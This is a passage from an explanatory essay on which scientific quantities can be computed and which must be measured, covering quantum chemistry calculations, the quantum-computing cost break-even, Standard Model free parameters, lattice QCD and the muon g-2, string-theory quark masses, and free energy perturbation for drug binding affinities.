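Other calculations are long because they have many steps. Programs that simulate proteins avoid most of the quantum mechanics by treating atoms as balls that push and pull on one another, with forces that researchers have partly fitted to measurements. The programs move the atoms about two femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds) at a time, because longer steps would miss the fastest vibrations. Simulating one millisecond of motion takes 5 × 10¹¹ steps, or about 16 years on a computer that performs a thousand steps per second. Each step starts from the result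 of the previous one, so extra processors help only by making each step faster.

### Reaction rates without the reaction

A quantum computer would remove the first difficulty, because it stores the amplitudes in its own quantum state. McClean, Rubin and colleagues (2021), in *What the foundations of quantum computer science teach us about chemistry*, call such a simulation a "digital experiment" and ask what limits would remain. One limit is that no general method exists for fast-forwarding quantum systems, so a quantum computer that tracks every detail of a process will usually take at least as long as the process does. Iron can take months to rust, so simulating it this way could take months too.

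Chemists avoid the wait by calculating the rate of a reaction without following it. In transition state theory, the rate is

k = (k_BT/h) e^(−ΔG/RT),

where T is the temperature, k_B, h and R are known constants, and ΔG is the free-energy barrier, the height of the energetic "hill" that molecules must cross to react. At 25°C, a barrier of 25 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol) means that a molecule waits about four days on average before it reacts. Simulating those four days at two femtoseconds per step would take 1.7 × 10²⁰ steps. The formula needs only the free energies at the bottom and the top of the hill.

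But the energies have to be accurate. Chemists call an error of about 1 kcal/mol "chemical accuracy", and even an error that small in the barrier changes the predicted rate about fivefold.

McClean and colleagues point out that this shortcut relies on past experiments. The formula assumes that the molecules stay close to thermal equilibrium, and chemists trust it because it has worked for so many reactions. No algorithm can tell whether certain theoretical chains of particles ever reach equilibrium. McClean and colleagues use such results to argue that we should treat some chemical questions as having no general method of solution, a step they admit is controversial. But the proofs apply to infinitely large systems, and a long enough calculation would give the answer for a finite one.

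Their example from the synthesis of natural products is more practical. It can be very hard to calculate whether any series of reactions leads from simple ingredients to a complicated molecule. A chemist who finds the molecule in a plant knows that such a series exists, because the plant made the molecule that way.

### How data make hard problems easy

Huang, Broughton and colleagues (2020), in *Power of data in quantum machine learning*, proved that measurements can make a hard calculation easy. In their simplest example, a user sets the starting amplitudes of a quantum device, the device runs a process of any complexity, and the user reads off an average result f. With two real starting amplitudes, x₁ and x₂, quantum mechanics guarantees that

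f = ax₁² + bx₁x₂ + cx₂².

Calculating a, b and c from the device's design may be extremely hard. But readings at the settings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) are enough to solve for all three, and we can then predict the reading at every other setting with simple arithmetic.

With p amplitudes there are up to p² coefficients, and about p²/ε² readings are enough to predict f with an average error of ε. If an ordinary computer could calculate f efficiently for every such device without data, quantum computers would be no more powerful than ordinary ones, which few computer scientists believe. The method needs a great many readings when p is large, and n two-level particles can have 2ⁿ amplitudes. The coefficients also describe only one process, so a user who changes the process has to measure again.

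*Provably efficient machine learning for quantum many-body problems* (Huang, Kueng and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to ground states, the lowest-energy states of quantum systems. Suppose a magnetic material has n particles and m adjustable settings, such as the strengths of the forces between neighbours. An experimenter chooses sets of values for these settings at random, prepares the ground state for each set, and measures every particle along one of three directions, also chosen at random. Physicists call the resulting record a classical shadow. To predict the ground state for a new set of values, a program takes a weighted average of the old records, with weights that depend on how the new values compare with the old ones.

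They proved that this program can learn to predict properties that involve only a few particles at a time, with a small average error. The data it needs grows as a power of m, and the computing time grows only in proportion to n. The proof assumes that particles interact locally, that the system changes smoothly with the settings, and that reaching the next energy level always takes at least a fixed amount of energy. This last condition keeps the material in a single phase. A later paper, *Exponentially improved efficient machine learning for quantum many-body states with provable guarantees* (2023), drops the condition on energy levels and requires only that the state changes continuously.

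The guarantee covers the average over all settings, so the program could be badly wrong at a few of them. High accuracy also requires a lot of data. In the 2021 result, halving the permitted squared error can square the number of examples needed, for instance from a thousand to a million. Huang and colleagues show that no method can avoid this without stronger assumptions.

If an ordinary computer could match this guarantee without data, it could also quickly solve NP-complete problems, a large class for which nobody knows a fast method. However, physical processes may be unable to solve the hardest of these problems quickly either. Cooling a material does not always bring it to its ground state, since it can get stuck in a higher-energy state, as glass does. After reviewing proposals to compute with soap bubbles, folding proteins and other physical systems, Aaronson argues in *NP-complete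 Problems and Physical Reality* for treating the hardness of NP-complete problems as a basic fact about the physical world. Proteins fold even though finding the lowest-energy shape for an arbitrary sequence is NP-complete. This need not be a counterexample, because *Funnels, Pathways and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding* notes that only a small fraction of possible sequences fold reliably.

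An experiment therefore takes less work than the calculation only where a physical process produces the answer easily and a computer does not. Huang and colleagues constructed one such case, in which a quantum process can generate the data efficiently but, assuming that factoring large numbers is hard, an ordinary computer without the data cannot match the predictions of one that has it. They describe the case as contrived, and it is unknown how many useful materials resemble it.

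### Recent progress in calculating molecules

Most calculations in chemistry and materials science use density functional theory. It replaces the 2ⁿ amplitudes with the density of electrons at each point in space, so the computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons instead of exponentially. The theory would be exact if anyone knew its exchange-correlation functional, the term that covers the subtler ways electrons affect each other. Researchers instead choose among hundreds of approximations to it, sometimes by checking them against experiments.

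*Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents Skala, a neural network trained to supply the exchange-correlation term. On a standard benchmark that excludes most metals, its error was 2.8 kcal/mol, compared with 3.2 for the best of the more computationally demanding conventional functionals tested. Skala was trained on about 400,000 energy differences, almost all calculated with slower, more accurate methods. This supports the view that computing can replace experiments, although chemists trust the slower methods partly because their results agree with measurements.

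Skala is still not accurate enough to predict many reaction rates. Its average error on a set of 76 reaction barriers was 1.75 kcal/mol, and an error of that size changes a predicted rate at room temperature about 19-fold. More accurate methods still require too much computation for routine simulations of large systems, according to *Molecular Implementation of the Machine-Learned Skala Exchange-Correlation Functional in CP2K through GauXC* (2026).

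Human insight has also greatly reduced the computation that some problems need. The FeMo-cofactor is a cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulfur atoms that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, and researchers often cited it as a molecule that only a quantum computer could simulate. The usual model has 152 places for electrons, so an exact state could need up to 2¹⁵², or about 6 × 10⁴⁵, amplitudes. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, realised that its low-energy states are mostly simple, and that the hard part is finding which of them is lowest. They started with 78,750 guesses, discarded most of them with fast methods, and used slower methods only on the best few.

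The calculation gave the lowest energy of a simplified model to within about 1.25 kcal/mol and took about 2.8 million core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core running for an hour). The result relies on extrapolation, and one direct method of calculating it would take about 4 billion core-hours. No laboratory can measure the total energy of this model, so the calculation did not replace an experiment. At least two arrangements of the electrons had equally low energies within the error, so the calculation could not identify the true ground state.

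Neural networks have not yet beaten this result. *Spin-adapted neural network backflow for symmetry-preserving simulations of strongly correlated electrons* (2026) reports an energy for the same cofactor that is lower than one established method gives but higher than the best conventional estimate. A simpler version of the network found a low energy but physically wrong spins, so a good energy did not guarantee that other quantities were right.

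For some useful materials, ordinary computers already come close to measured values. *Towards Quantum Advantage in Chemistry* (2025) describes calculations for glowing iridium and platinum compounds, with an average error of 0.05 electronvolts (about 1.2 kcal/mol) against experiment. Ordinary computers could handle these compounds up to a size that would need about 200 error-corrected qubits on a quantum computer.

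### What a quantum computer would have to cost

In *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026) compared the cost of calculations on ordinary and quantum computers. They divided the cost of each calculation on ordinary computers by the hours a future quantum computer would need for it, which gives the hourly price at which the two would cost the same. This break-even price was below $1,400 for six of the seven systems. They compared it with $7,000, the current price of an hour on a 36-qubit machine, although the calculations would need millions of qubits. For the FeMo-cofactor, the break-even price was between $721 and $12,114, depending on how they extrapolated the cost of the ordinary calculation.

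They assumed ordinary computing costs about four cents per core-hour. At that price, the calculation by Zhai and colleagues would cost about $114,000, and the direct version about $170 million.

These prices do not include the cost of finding mistakes. Koh and colleagues found that a published energy for a model of cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down drugs, was too high by about 20 kcal/mol. Calculations of this kind can settle on a wrong answer and still pass the usual convergence tests. An error that large in a reaction barrier would make the predicted rate wrong by a factor of more than 10¹⁴, which even a crude experiment would reveal.

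Quantum computers may be useful sooner as a source of data. In *Accelerating Quantum-Classical Auxiliary-Field Quantum Monte Carlo with Shadow-Trained Neural Quantum States*, Provazza, Knitter and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on classical shadows from a quantum computer, then used the network in a calculation on a classical computer of a reaction with a nickel catalyst. They estimate that this reduced the classical computation by about 99% compared with their earlier method. The network also corrected for noise that had made the standard method's results badly wrong.

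In July 2026, IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* reported three quantum calculations beyond the reach of leading classical methods. IBM (2026) describes one as a simulation of a quantum material with an uneven structure. The same month, Tomašev, McClean and Bausch (2026) wrote in *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* that the tasks on which quantum computers had already beaten classical ones were still some distance from useful applications.

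### Would free computing be enough?

We can tell a limit on computing from a limit on information by asking whether someone with unlimited, instantaneous computing could work out the quantity from the physical laws, constants and records we have today.

| Quantity | Would free computing be enough? |
|---|---|
| The trillionth cell in Rule 30's central column | Yes |
| The rate of a simple reaction between known molecules | Yes |
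| The lowest energy of the FeMo-cofactor model | Yes |
| The strength of a particular steel bar | No, because it depends on cracks and impurities that nobody has recorded |
| The path of one air molecule over the next second | No, because nobody can measure the starting state precisely enough |

Cheaper computing may help very little, even with problems that free computing would solve. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, a method whose cost doubles with every particle could handle only ten more particles for the same money, while density functional theory could handle ten times as many electrons. Exponential costs can therefore remain too high despite any likely improvement in hardware, unless someone finds a better method, as Zhai and colleagues did.

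If a laboratory can measure a quantity for $1,000 and calculating it costs $114,000, the calculation saves money only if computing becomes more than 114 times cheaper. A calculation can still be worth the higher price if the experiment would take years.

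## Constants of fundamental physics: which are measured and which computed

Even unlimited computing power could not determine the values of contingent parameters, because the known laws do not fix them. Physicists call these numbers the free parameters of a theory. The Standard Model, which describes all known particles and every force except gravity, has between 18 and 28 of them, depending on how physicists count. Once physicists have measured these parameters, they can calculate many other constants, including the mass of the proton.

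### Why only pure numbers count

The speed of light is 299,792,458 metres per second only because an international agreement defines the metre that way. If the metre were twice as long, the number would halve and nothing in nature would change. The proton, however, is about 1,836 times as heavy as the electron in any system of units. Only dimensionless numbers (those without units), such as this ratio, describe the world independently of the choice of units.

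The fine-structure constant α, about 1/137, has no units and measures the strength of electromagnetism. The energy needed to pull the electron out of a hydrogen atom is approximately α²/2, or about 1/37,600, of the energy equivalent of the electron's mass. The gravitational constant G has units, but physicists can combine it with the proton's mass m, the speed of light c and the reduced Planck constant ħ to get a number without units, Gm²/ħc. This number is about 5.9 × 10⁻³⁹, which shows how weak gravity is between two protons.

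### Counting the parameters

Mękała (2026), in *Modelling electroweak interactions at lepton colliders*, counts 18 parameters, while Adams (2019), in *The Degree of Fine-Tuning in our Universe*, counts 19, or 26 with neutrinos.

| Group | Parameters | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Quark masses | Up, down, strange, charm, bottom, top | 6 |
| Charged lepton masses | Electron, muon, tau | 9 |
| Force strengths | Three couplings, for the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces | 12 |
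| Higgs field | Its strength in empty space and the mass of its particle | 14 |
| Quark mixing | Three angles and a phase, which govern how quarks change type | 18 |
| Strong-force phase | One angle, which is zero as far as experiments can tell | 19 |
| Neutrinos | Three masses, three mixing angles and a phase | 26 |

Some physicists leave the strong-force phase out of the count. The original Standard Model treated neutrinos as massless, which experiments have since ruled out. Mękała gives neutrinos three phases instead of one, which would bring the total to 28. The two extra phases matter only if neutrinos are their own antiparticles, which is not yet known.

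Physicists can write all but one of the first 18 as pure numbers. The exception is the strength of the Higgs field, which is about 246 gigaelectronvolts (GeV). One GeV is slightly more than the mass of a proton. The field's strength sets the scale for all the other masses. The mass of a quark, for example, is a pure number multiplied by that strength. The strength itself is physically meaningful only in comparison with something outside the theory, such as gravity.

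These parameters determine other quantities. The W boson, a particle that carries the weak force, has a mass of vg/2, where v is the strength of the Higgs field and g is the weak coupling, about 0.652. This formula gives 80.2 GeV, and the measured value is 80.4 GeV. A similar formula gives 91.5 GeV for the Z boson, and the measured value is 91.2 GeV. Smaller quantum corrections account for most of the difference. Adams counts only seven numbers that matter much for atoms, stars and planets: the masses of the electron, up quark and down quark, and the strengths of the four forces.

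### Lattice QCD

Protons and neutrons belong to a large family of particles called hadrons, which consist of quarks held together by gluons, the carriers of the strong force. Quantum chromodynamics (QCD) is the part of the Standard Model that describes hadrons. Its only free parameters are the quark masses and the strong coupling.

For electromagnetism, physicists can start with a rough answer and add corrections that quickly become smaller. Inside a proton, the strong force is so strong that the corrections do not shrink, and this method fails. Lattice QCD instead simulates the theory on a computer. Prelovsek (2025), in *Lattice QCD calculations of hadron spectroscopy*, explains the method, which has five main steps:

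1. Replace continuous space and time with a grid of points in a finite box. A fine grid can have 128 points along each side and 192 steps of time, or about 400 million points.
2. Generate a random sample of gluon fields on the grid. Quantum theory requires an average over all possible fields, and a mathematical trick, treating time as an imaginary number, turns the weight of each field into an ordinary probability.
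3. Create a hadron at one time on the grid and calculate how strong its signal is t steps later. Averaged over the sample, the signal eventually falls as e^(−mt), so the rate at which it falls gives the hadron's mass m.
4. Adjust the quark masses until a few hadrons have the right masses relative to one another.
5. Repeat the calculation with finer grids and larger boxes, and extrapolate to a grid with no gaps and a box with no walls.

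A simulation with N types of quark needs N + 1 measured inputs, one to set each quark mass and one to set the strong coupling. *Hadronic vacuum polarization for the muon g-2 from lattice QCD* (Bazavov, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) uses four types of quark, and its five inputs are the masses of a pion, two kaons, the D_s meson and the omega baryon.

The computer works only with pure numbers, so it gives masses in units of the grid spacing. Suppose the omega baryon comes out at 0.508 and the proton at 0.285. The omega's measured mass is about 1,671 megaelectronvolts (MeV, a thousandth of a GeV), so the proton's mass must be 0.285/0.508 × 1,671, or about 938 MeV, a result that doesn't require the proton's measured mass as an input.

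Physicists need a handful of measurements, but they have some choice about which hadrons to measure and which to calculate. The Budapest-Marseille-Wuppertal (BMW) collaboration first set its scale with the omega's mass and later switched to a number that describes how pions decay. Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues (2026) report in *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* that the two scales agreed.

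*Unveiling the Strong Interaction origin of Baryon Masses with Lattice QCD* (Hu, Du and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) predicted the masses of the lightest baryons, which are hadrons with three quarks, containing up, down, strange and charm quarks. The results agreed with experiment to within 1%, and also included masses for baryons that had no measured value. The calculation left out electromagnetism and the difference between the up and down quark masses. Each could change the results by about 1%, so higher accuracy would require including both.

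The masses of the proton's three light quarks add up to only about 10 MeV. The strong force amplifies the quarks' contribution several times over, but most of the proton's 938 MeV still comes from the gluon field. Someone who knew the quark masses but could not do the QCD calculation would therefore know very little about the mass of ordinary matter.

The properties of many hadrons are still hard to calculate because these hadrons quickly decay into other particles. Most of these decay mainly into three or more particles, and *Multi-Hadron Scattering from Lattice Quantum Chromodynamics* (Yan, 2026) describes research on such cases as still at an early stage. Yan calculated the mass and lifetime of one of them, the omega meson, in agreement with experiment, and then made predictions for another particle whose existence physicists still dispute.

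### The muon's magnetism

The muon is a heavier relative of the electron and behaves like a tiny magnet. The simplest theory gives its magnetic strength, g, as exactly 2. Particles that briefly appear and vanish around the muon make g slightly larger, and physicists express the excess as a = (g − 2)/2. Undiscovered particles would contribute too, so a difference between the measured and calculated values of a could reveal them.

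Stokes and colleagues list the contributions to the 2025 consensus prediction:

| Source | Contribution to a (× 10⁻¹⁰) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetism | 11,658,471.88 | 0.02 |
| Weak force and Higgs boson | 15.44 | 0.04 |
| Hadrons: vacuum polarisation | 704.5 | 6.1 |
| Hadrons: light-by-light scattering | 11.55 | 0.99 |
| Total | 11,659,203.3 | 6.2 |

Hadrons contribute only about 0.006% of the total but almost all of the uncertainty. For years, physicists derived the larger hadronic part from measurements of how often colliding electrons and positrons produce hadrons, rather than calculating it from QCD. In 2020, this method gave 693.1 ± 4.0 for the main term, in the units of the table. The resulting prediction for a was about four standard deviations below the measured value, and many physicists hoped that a new particle was responsible.

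The BMW collaboration calculated the same term with lattice QCD and got a larger value, which removed most of the discrepancy. Other groups confirmed the larger value. The CMD-3 experiment measured electron-positron collisions again, and its results differed from those of earlier experiments. In 2025, the physicists who maintain the consensus prediction switched to lattice QCD, which gives 713.2 ± 6.1 for the main term. *Precision Muon Physics* (2026) gives the new prediction for a as 0.00116592033, which agrees with the measured 0.00116592072 within the uncertainties.

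The agreement has held since. Stokes and colleagues took less than 5% of the main term from collision data, at energies where the experiments agree, and calculated the rest with lattice QCD. Their prediction is half a standard deviation from the measurement. Alexandrou, Bacchio and colleagues (2026), in *The hadronic-vacuum-polarization contribution to the muon anomalous magnetic moment*, used a different way of putting quarks on the grid and got 714.9 ± 8.1. Both groups hid their results from themselves until they had settled the analysis, so they could not steer it towards the measured value.

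The older collision data still need an explanation. Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don’t Add Up* (2026) describes a clash between the new calculations and other experiments. In *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD*, Beltran, Conigli and colleagues (2026) calculated a smaller hadronic term and found that their result differs by 4.6 standard deviations from estimates that exclude CMD-3. In *Lepton Magnetic Moments*, Jegerlehner (2026) argues that correcting the collision data for the way photons mix with a short-lived hadron would largely close the gap.

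In this case, calculation replaced a measured input and exposed a probable problem in the measurements. But experimenters have measured a itself to 124 parts per billion, while the consensus prediction is accurate only to 530. Physicists also needed the measurement to test the Standard Model, since no calculation within the model can show whether other particles exist.

### Quark masses from string theory

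Lattice QCD takes the quark masses as inputs. Many physicists hope that a deeper theory will determine them, and string theory is the best-known candidate. It replaces point particles with vibrating strings, and its basic equations have no adjustable dimensionless numbers. The version used to calculate quark masses needs ten dimensions, six of which curl up into a space too small to see. A quark's mass depends on how the wave patterns of the quark and Higgs fields overlap in that space. The size and shape of the space depend on numbers called moduli.

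Calculating a mass requires the exact geometry of the space, for which nobody has a formula. *Computation of Quark Masses from String Theory* (Constantin, Fraser-Taliente et al., 2024) used neural networks to approximate it. For one model, the paper calculated the numbers that determine the masses of the up, charm and top quarks, with an estimated error of about 10%. The up quark had no mass in this model. The calculation took about half a day on a 12-core processor for each choice of shape.

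In November 2026, Google DeepMind researchers Chervonyi, Ruehle and Tomasev showed in *From Top to Bottom* that the same curled-up space has a second problem. At the very high energies where string theory applies, the top quark should be 200 to 350 times as heavy as the charm quark. A rough calculation for one shape gave a ratio of 220, but the full calculation gave 2.1. The researchers traced the low value to the mathematics of the space, which keeps the ratio below about 3 for all smooth shapes.

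They then scanned two databases of models, with 63,325 and 2,112 entries, for a smooth space in which the up, charm and top quarks could all have mass without extra corrections. Only one model met this condition. With the help of Google's Gemini models, they searched its moduli and found values that gave realistic masses for the top, charm, up and bottom quarks, which span five orders of magnitude. The strange and down quarks still had no mass, and giving them one would require changing the model.

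The researchers searched for moduli that reproduced the measured quark masses, so they have not yet predicted those masses. In one of their two mechanisms, the number that determines a quark's mass is a sum of contributions from different parts of the space, and for certain shapes these contributions cancel exactly. If the shape differs from such a case by a small amount δ, the mass is proportional to δ. Choosing a suitably small δ makes the charm quark about 0.3% as heavy as the top quark, so the free parameter is now the shape of the space instead of the quark's mass. The space that Constantin and colleagues used has 24 moduli, while there are only six quark masses.

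The scan still tested the models, since most failed whatever values their moduli took. To turn the surviving model into a prediction, physicists would have to calculate the values the moduli settle into without using the measured masses. Constantin and colleagues hope that combining such a calculation with theirs could explain the parameters of the Standard Model.

### Could anyone derive the constants?

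Physicists have often derived numbers that they once had to measure. Spectroscopists measured the constant that sets the colours of hydrogen's light decades before Niels Bohr derived it in 1913 from the electron's mass and charge and Planck's constant. Physicists also measured the masses of hadrons before they could compute them. Theories that unite the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces would relate some of the remaining parameters to one another, although Mękała notes that these theories need extra assumptions. One view is that the Standard Model's parameters look arbitrary only because physicists have not found the theory behind it.

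The opposing view is that many of the constants are accidents of our region of the universe. In 1596, Johannes Kepler tried to use the five regular solids to derive the planets' distances from the Sun, but those distances depend mostly on how the solar system happened to form. String theory may have an enormous number of stable states, or vacua, each with its own particles and constants. Adams gives 10⁵⁰⁰ as a typical estimate. If different regions of the universe are in different vacua, no reasoner could work out our constants from the theory alone.

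With that many vacua, even a correct theory might predict few digits of the constants. There are 10¹⁵⁶ ways to assign six digits to each of 26 constants. If the vacua covered these combinations evenly, about 10³⁴⁴ of them would match all 26 constants to six digits and differ in later ones, so physicists would have to keep measuring to find out which vacuum is ours. But nobody knows how the vacua are distributed, and a theory that allowed only a few realistic ones would predict much more.

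Supporters of the second view add that observers can exist only where the constants allow stars and planets to form. This restriction might explain why the energy of empty space is about 120 orders of magnitude smaller than some theoretical expectations. It cannot explain every constant, because some, such as the mass of the top quark, have almost no effect on stars or planets. Adams also points out that physicists lack the probabilities needed to test such arguments, and that nobody can observe the other regions.

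The six quark masses are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, as random draws might be. This is weak evidence that no deeper rule sets them, but six numbers are too few to rule one out. Mękała notes that no theory yet accounts for all 18 parameters from first principles. Until one does, even a very capable AI has to treat them as contingent parameters.

### When more digits matter

This dispute has no practical effect on most of science, because physicists have already measured the constants and anyone can look them up. Physicists know the fine-structure constant to about 1.5 parts in ten billion. An error of that size changes the calculated binding energy of hydrogen by about four billionths of an electronvolt, ten million times less than chemical accuracy (1 kcal/mol), so better values would not help anyone design a drug or a battery.

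Other constants are known less precisely. CERN Courier's *How strong is the strong interaction?* (2026) reports that a lattice calculation has reduced the uncertainty in the strong coupling to 0.5%. Since such calculations start from existing measurements, better methods and more computing could probably add digits without a new experiment. No accepted theory predicts the neutrino masses, however, and experiments have measured only the differences between their squares.

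Tests of the Standard Model also need more precise values, because a new particle might change a measured value only slightly. Mękała estimates that future colliders could measure how strongly light quarks interact with the Z boson about ten times more precisely than is possible today. European particle physicists have named one such machine, the Future Circular Collider, as their priority for CERN after the Large Hadron Collider. The upgraded Large Hadron Collider should run until the early 2040s.

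## Binding affinities: fixed by physics but usually measured

The known laws of physics determine how strongly a drug attaches to a protein, though they don't determine the electron's mass. Chemists still usually measure the strength of this attachment, called the binding affinity, because it is hard to calculate accurately.

In water, drug molecules keep attaching to proteins and coming off again. The dissociation constant, K_d, describes the balance:

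K_d = [P][L]/[PL],

where [P] and [L] are the concentrations of free protein and free drug, and [PL] is the concentration of the two joined together. K_d is also the concentration of free drug at which half the protein molecules hold one, so a smaller K_d means tighter binding. If K_d is 10 nanomolar (10⁻⁸ moles per litre), then 10 nanomolar of free drug occupies half the protein and 90 nanomolar occupies 90% of it.

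Chemists often convert K_d to a free energy:

ΔG = RT ln K_d,

where R is the gas constant, T is the temperature and K_d is in moles per litre. At 25°C, a factor of ten in K_d corresponds to about 1.4 kcal/mol. A K_d of 10 nanomolar gives a ΔG of −10.9 kcal/mol, and an error of only 1.4 in that figure makes the predicted K_d wrong by a factor of ten.

Binding affinity is a hard case for the claim that some quantities have to be measured. Chemists know the structural formula of a drug, and they can look up the sequence of almost any human protein. They know the relevant laws and constants far more precisely than they need to. They don't need an exact starting state, because the affinity is an average over all the arrangements the atoms take up at a given temperature, acidity and salt concentration. With unlimited computing power, they could therefore calculate the affinity, so this system-specific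 constant is a contingent parameter only in practice.

### Free energy perturbation

Suppose a chemist has measured the affinity of drug A and wonders whether drug B, which has a chlorine atom in place of one hydrogen, binds more tightly. Simulating the binding itself would take far too long, because a tightly bound drug can stay attached for minutes, and even a millisecond can take years to simulate. Free energy perturbation (FEP) instead turns A into B inside the computer:

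1. Place A in the protein, using a three-dimensional structure that usually comes from X-ray crystallography.
2. Define a series of imaginary molecules between A and B. In the simplest version, their energy is (1 − λ)U_A + λU_B, where U_A and U_B are the energies with A and with B, and λ rises from 0 to 1, often in about a dozen stages.
3. Simulate the moving atoms at each stage and record many snapshots. For each snapshot, calculate how much the energy U would change if the molecule were at the next stage.
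4. Convert these energy changes into a free energy using Zwanzig's formula, which *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* gives as the foundation of the method: ΔG = −k_BT ln⟨e^(−(U_next − U_now)/k_BT)⟩. The angle brackets mean an average over the snapshots. Add up the results for all the stages.
5. Repeat the whole calculation in water without the protein, and subtract.

The subtraction works because the change in free energy depends only on where a process starts and ends. We can get from A in water to B in the protein by letting A bind and then changing it into B, or by changing it first and letting B bind. The total change is the same for both routes, so the difference between the two affinities equals the difference between the free energy changes of turning A into B in the protein and in water. If turning A into B raises the free energy by 3.0 kcal/mol in water but only 1.6 in the protein,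 B binds 1.4 kcal/mol more tightly, and its K_d is ten times smaller. The chemist still needs the measured affinity of A to get a value for B.

### Sources of error

A simulation can miss rare but important arrangements of the atoms. Suppose switching to the next stage would raise the energy by 5 kcal/mol in 999 of every 1,000 snapshots, but would lower it by 3 kcal/mol in the remaining one, where part of the protein has moved aside. Zwanzig's formula gives a free energy of about 1.1 kcal/mol. If the simulation misses the rare snapshot, the result is 5 kcal/mol, which makes K_d wrong by a factor of about 700. Using more stages reduces this problem by making each change smaller, but some protein movements are too slow for any practical simulation to capture.

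Averaging many simulations from different starting positions also helps. The atoms' paths are chaotic, so single runs can give very different answers, but the average is more stable. Bhati, Wan and Coveney (2024), in *Equilibrium and Nonequilibrium Ensemble Methods*, used such averages to calculate absolute affinities, which do not rely on a reference drug, for 219 drug-protein pairs. They report errors below 1 kcal/mol.

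Averaging cannot correct errors in the force field, which approximates the forces between atoms. The force field is based partly on measurements, so free energy perturbation (FEP) is not a pure first-principles calculation, although it does not use a large collection of measured affinities.

The chemist may also not know where all the hydrogen atoms are. Some chemical groups can gain or lose one depending on their surroundings, which changes their electric charge. In *The maximal and current accuracy of rigorous protein-ligand binding free energy calculations*, Ross, Lu and colleagues (2023) found this problem in several drugs that bind to the protein TNKS2. Including both forms of each drug in the calculation reduced the typical error from 2.10 to 1.60 kcal/mol.

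The starting structure causes similar problems. Crystal structures can lack flexible parts of the protein, and a group of atoms in the drug may start in the wrong orientation and never rotate out of it during the simulation. For the protein MCL1, Ross and colleagues reduced the error from 1.41 to 1.24 kcal/mol by adding the other orientations of such groups.

For closely related drugs with the same charge, errors can be close to 1 kcal/mol. But *Estimation of Absolute Binding Free Energies for Drugs That Bind Multiple Proteins* notes that errors on large data sets are typically several kcal/mol.

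### How well laboratories agree

Measured affinities contain errors too. Ross and colleagues at the software company Schrödinger collected cases in which researchers had measured the same compounds with at least two laboratory methods. They then tested the company's own FEP program, FEP+, on 1,237 compounds. In both comparisons they looked at how much more tightly one compound binds than another.

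| | Two laboratory methods | FEP+ and the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Typical difference (root mean square) | 0.91 kcal/mol | 1.25 kcal/mol |
| Within 1 kcal/mol | 83.0% | 57.5% |
| More than 2 kcal/mol apart | 2.1% | 12.9% |
| Squared correlation (R²) | 0.79 | 0.56 |

A difference of 0.91 kcal/mol is a factor of about 4.6 in affinity, and 1.25 kcal/mol is a factor of about eight. Repeating an experiment in the same laboratory gives much closer agreement, so most of the disagreement comes from differences between the methods. For example, concentrations can be slightly wrong, and one compound soaked into glass containers but not plastic ones, which distorted its measured affinity. For one series of compounds, two laboratory methods disagreed by more than 2.5 kcal/mol, which was larger than the error of FEP+ on any series.

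FEP+ is probably less accurate in ordinary use than in these tests. Ross and colleagues already had the measured affinities when they ran the program, and they prepared the structures as carefully as their time allowed. Most of their test cases came from earlier papers on FEP, which are more likely to report successes than failures. They acknowledge both problems and note that errors are usually larger when the prediction comes before the measurement.

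### Noisy measurements limit the score

Ross and colleagues slightly overestimate the lower limit on the error of any prediction method by setting it equal to the disagreement between laboratories. A comparison of two laboratory methods includes the errors of both, while a comparison of a prediction with one method includes laboratory error only once. If the two methods are equally noisy and their errors are independent, a perfect prediction would differ from either by 0.91/√2, or 0.64 kcal/mol. Removing that much noise from the FEP+ result leaves √(1.25² − 0.64²), or about 1.07 kcal/mol, as the error of FEP+ itself.

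Noise also limits correlations. The correlation r is 1 when predictions and measurements lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relation. Suppose each measurement y is the true affinity t plus independent noise. The reliability of the measurements is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between compounds:

reliability = var(t)/var(y).

A perfect model predicts t every time, and its correlation with the measurements is

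r = var(t)/√(var(t) × var(y)) = √reliability.

When two sets of measurements are equally noisy, the correlation between them equals their reliability. In the survey by Ross and colleagues, R² between laboratory methods was 0.79, so r was about 0.89. If that is the reliability, a perfect model's expected correlation with the measurements is at most √0.89, or about 0.94. FEP+ had a correlation of about 0.75 with the measurements, which implies a correlation of about 0.79 with the true affinities.

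The limit is lower when the compounds are more alike. With the same noise, and true affinities that typically vary by only 0.6 kcal/mol, a perfect model would score about 0.80. Someone who saw that score could easily think the model was mediocre, even though every disagreement between its predictions and the measurements came from laboratory error.

A calculation can therefore be more accurate than the measurements used to judge it. Showing this would take better measurements, or the average of several independent ones. A model that learns from many noisy measurements can also average out much of their random error. But if a laboratory's concentrations are always wrong in the same way, a model can learn that error and score above the limit without predicting the true affinities any better.

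Imperfect predictions can still save a lot of laboratory work. Suppose a chemist is considering 100 variants of a drug whose true affinities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 kcal/mol. The best of the 100 typically binds about 70 times more tightly than the average, but finding it by experiment means making and measuring all of them. If the chemist makes only the variant that a model ranks first, it typically binds about 30 times more tightly than the average when the correlation between predicted and true affinities is 0.8, but only three or four times more tightly when the correlation is 0.3.

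### Models that learn from measured affinities

FEP takes many hours of computing per prediction on a graphics processor (GPU), so researchers have trained neural networks to do the job faster. One is *Boltz-2* (Passaro, Corso and colleagues, 2025), which MIT built with the drug company Recursion and its research laboratory Valence Labs. Boltz-2 uses a protein's sequence and a drug's formula to predict how the two fit together and then how tightly they bind. Its training data included about 1.2 million measured affinities, as well as measured protein structures from the Protein Data Bank and elsewhere.

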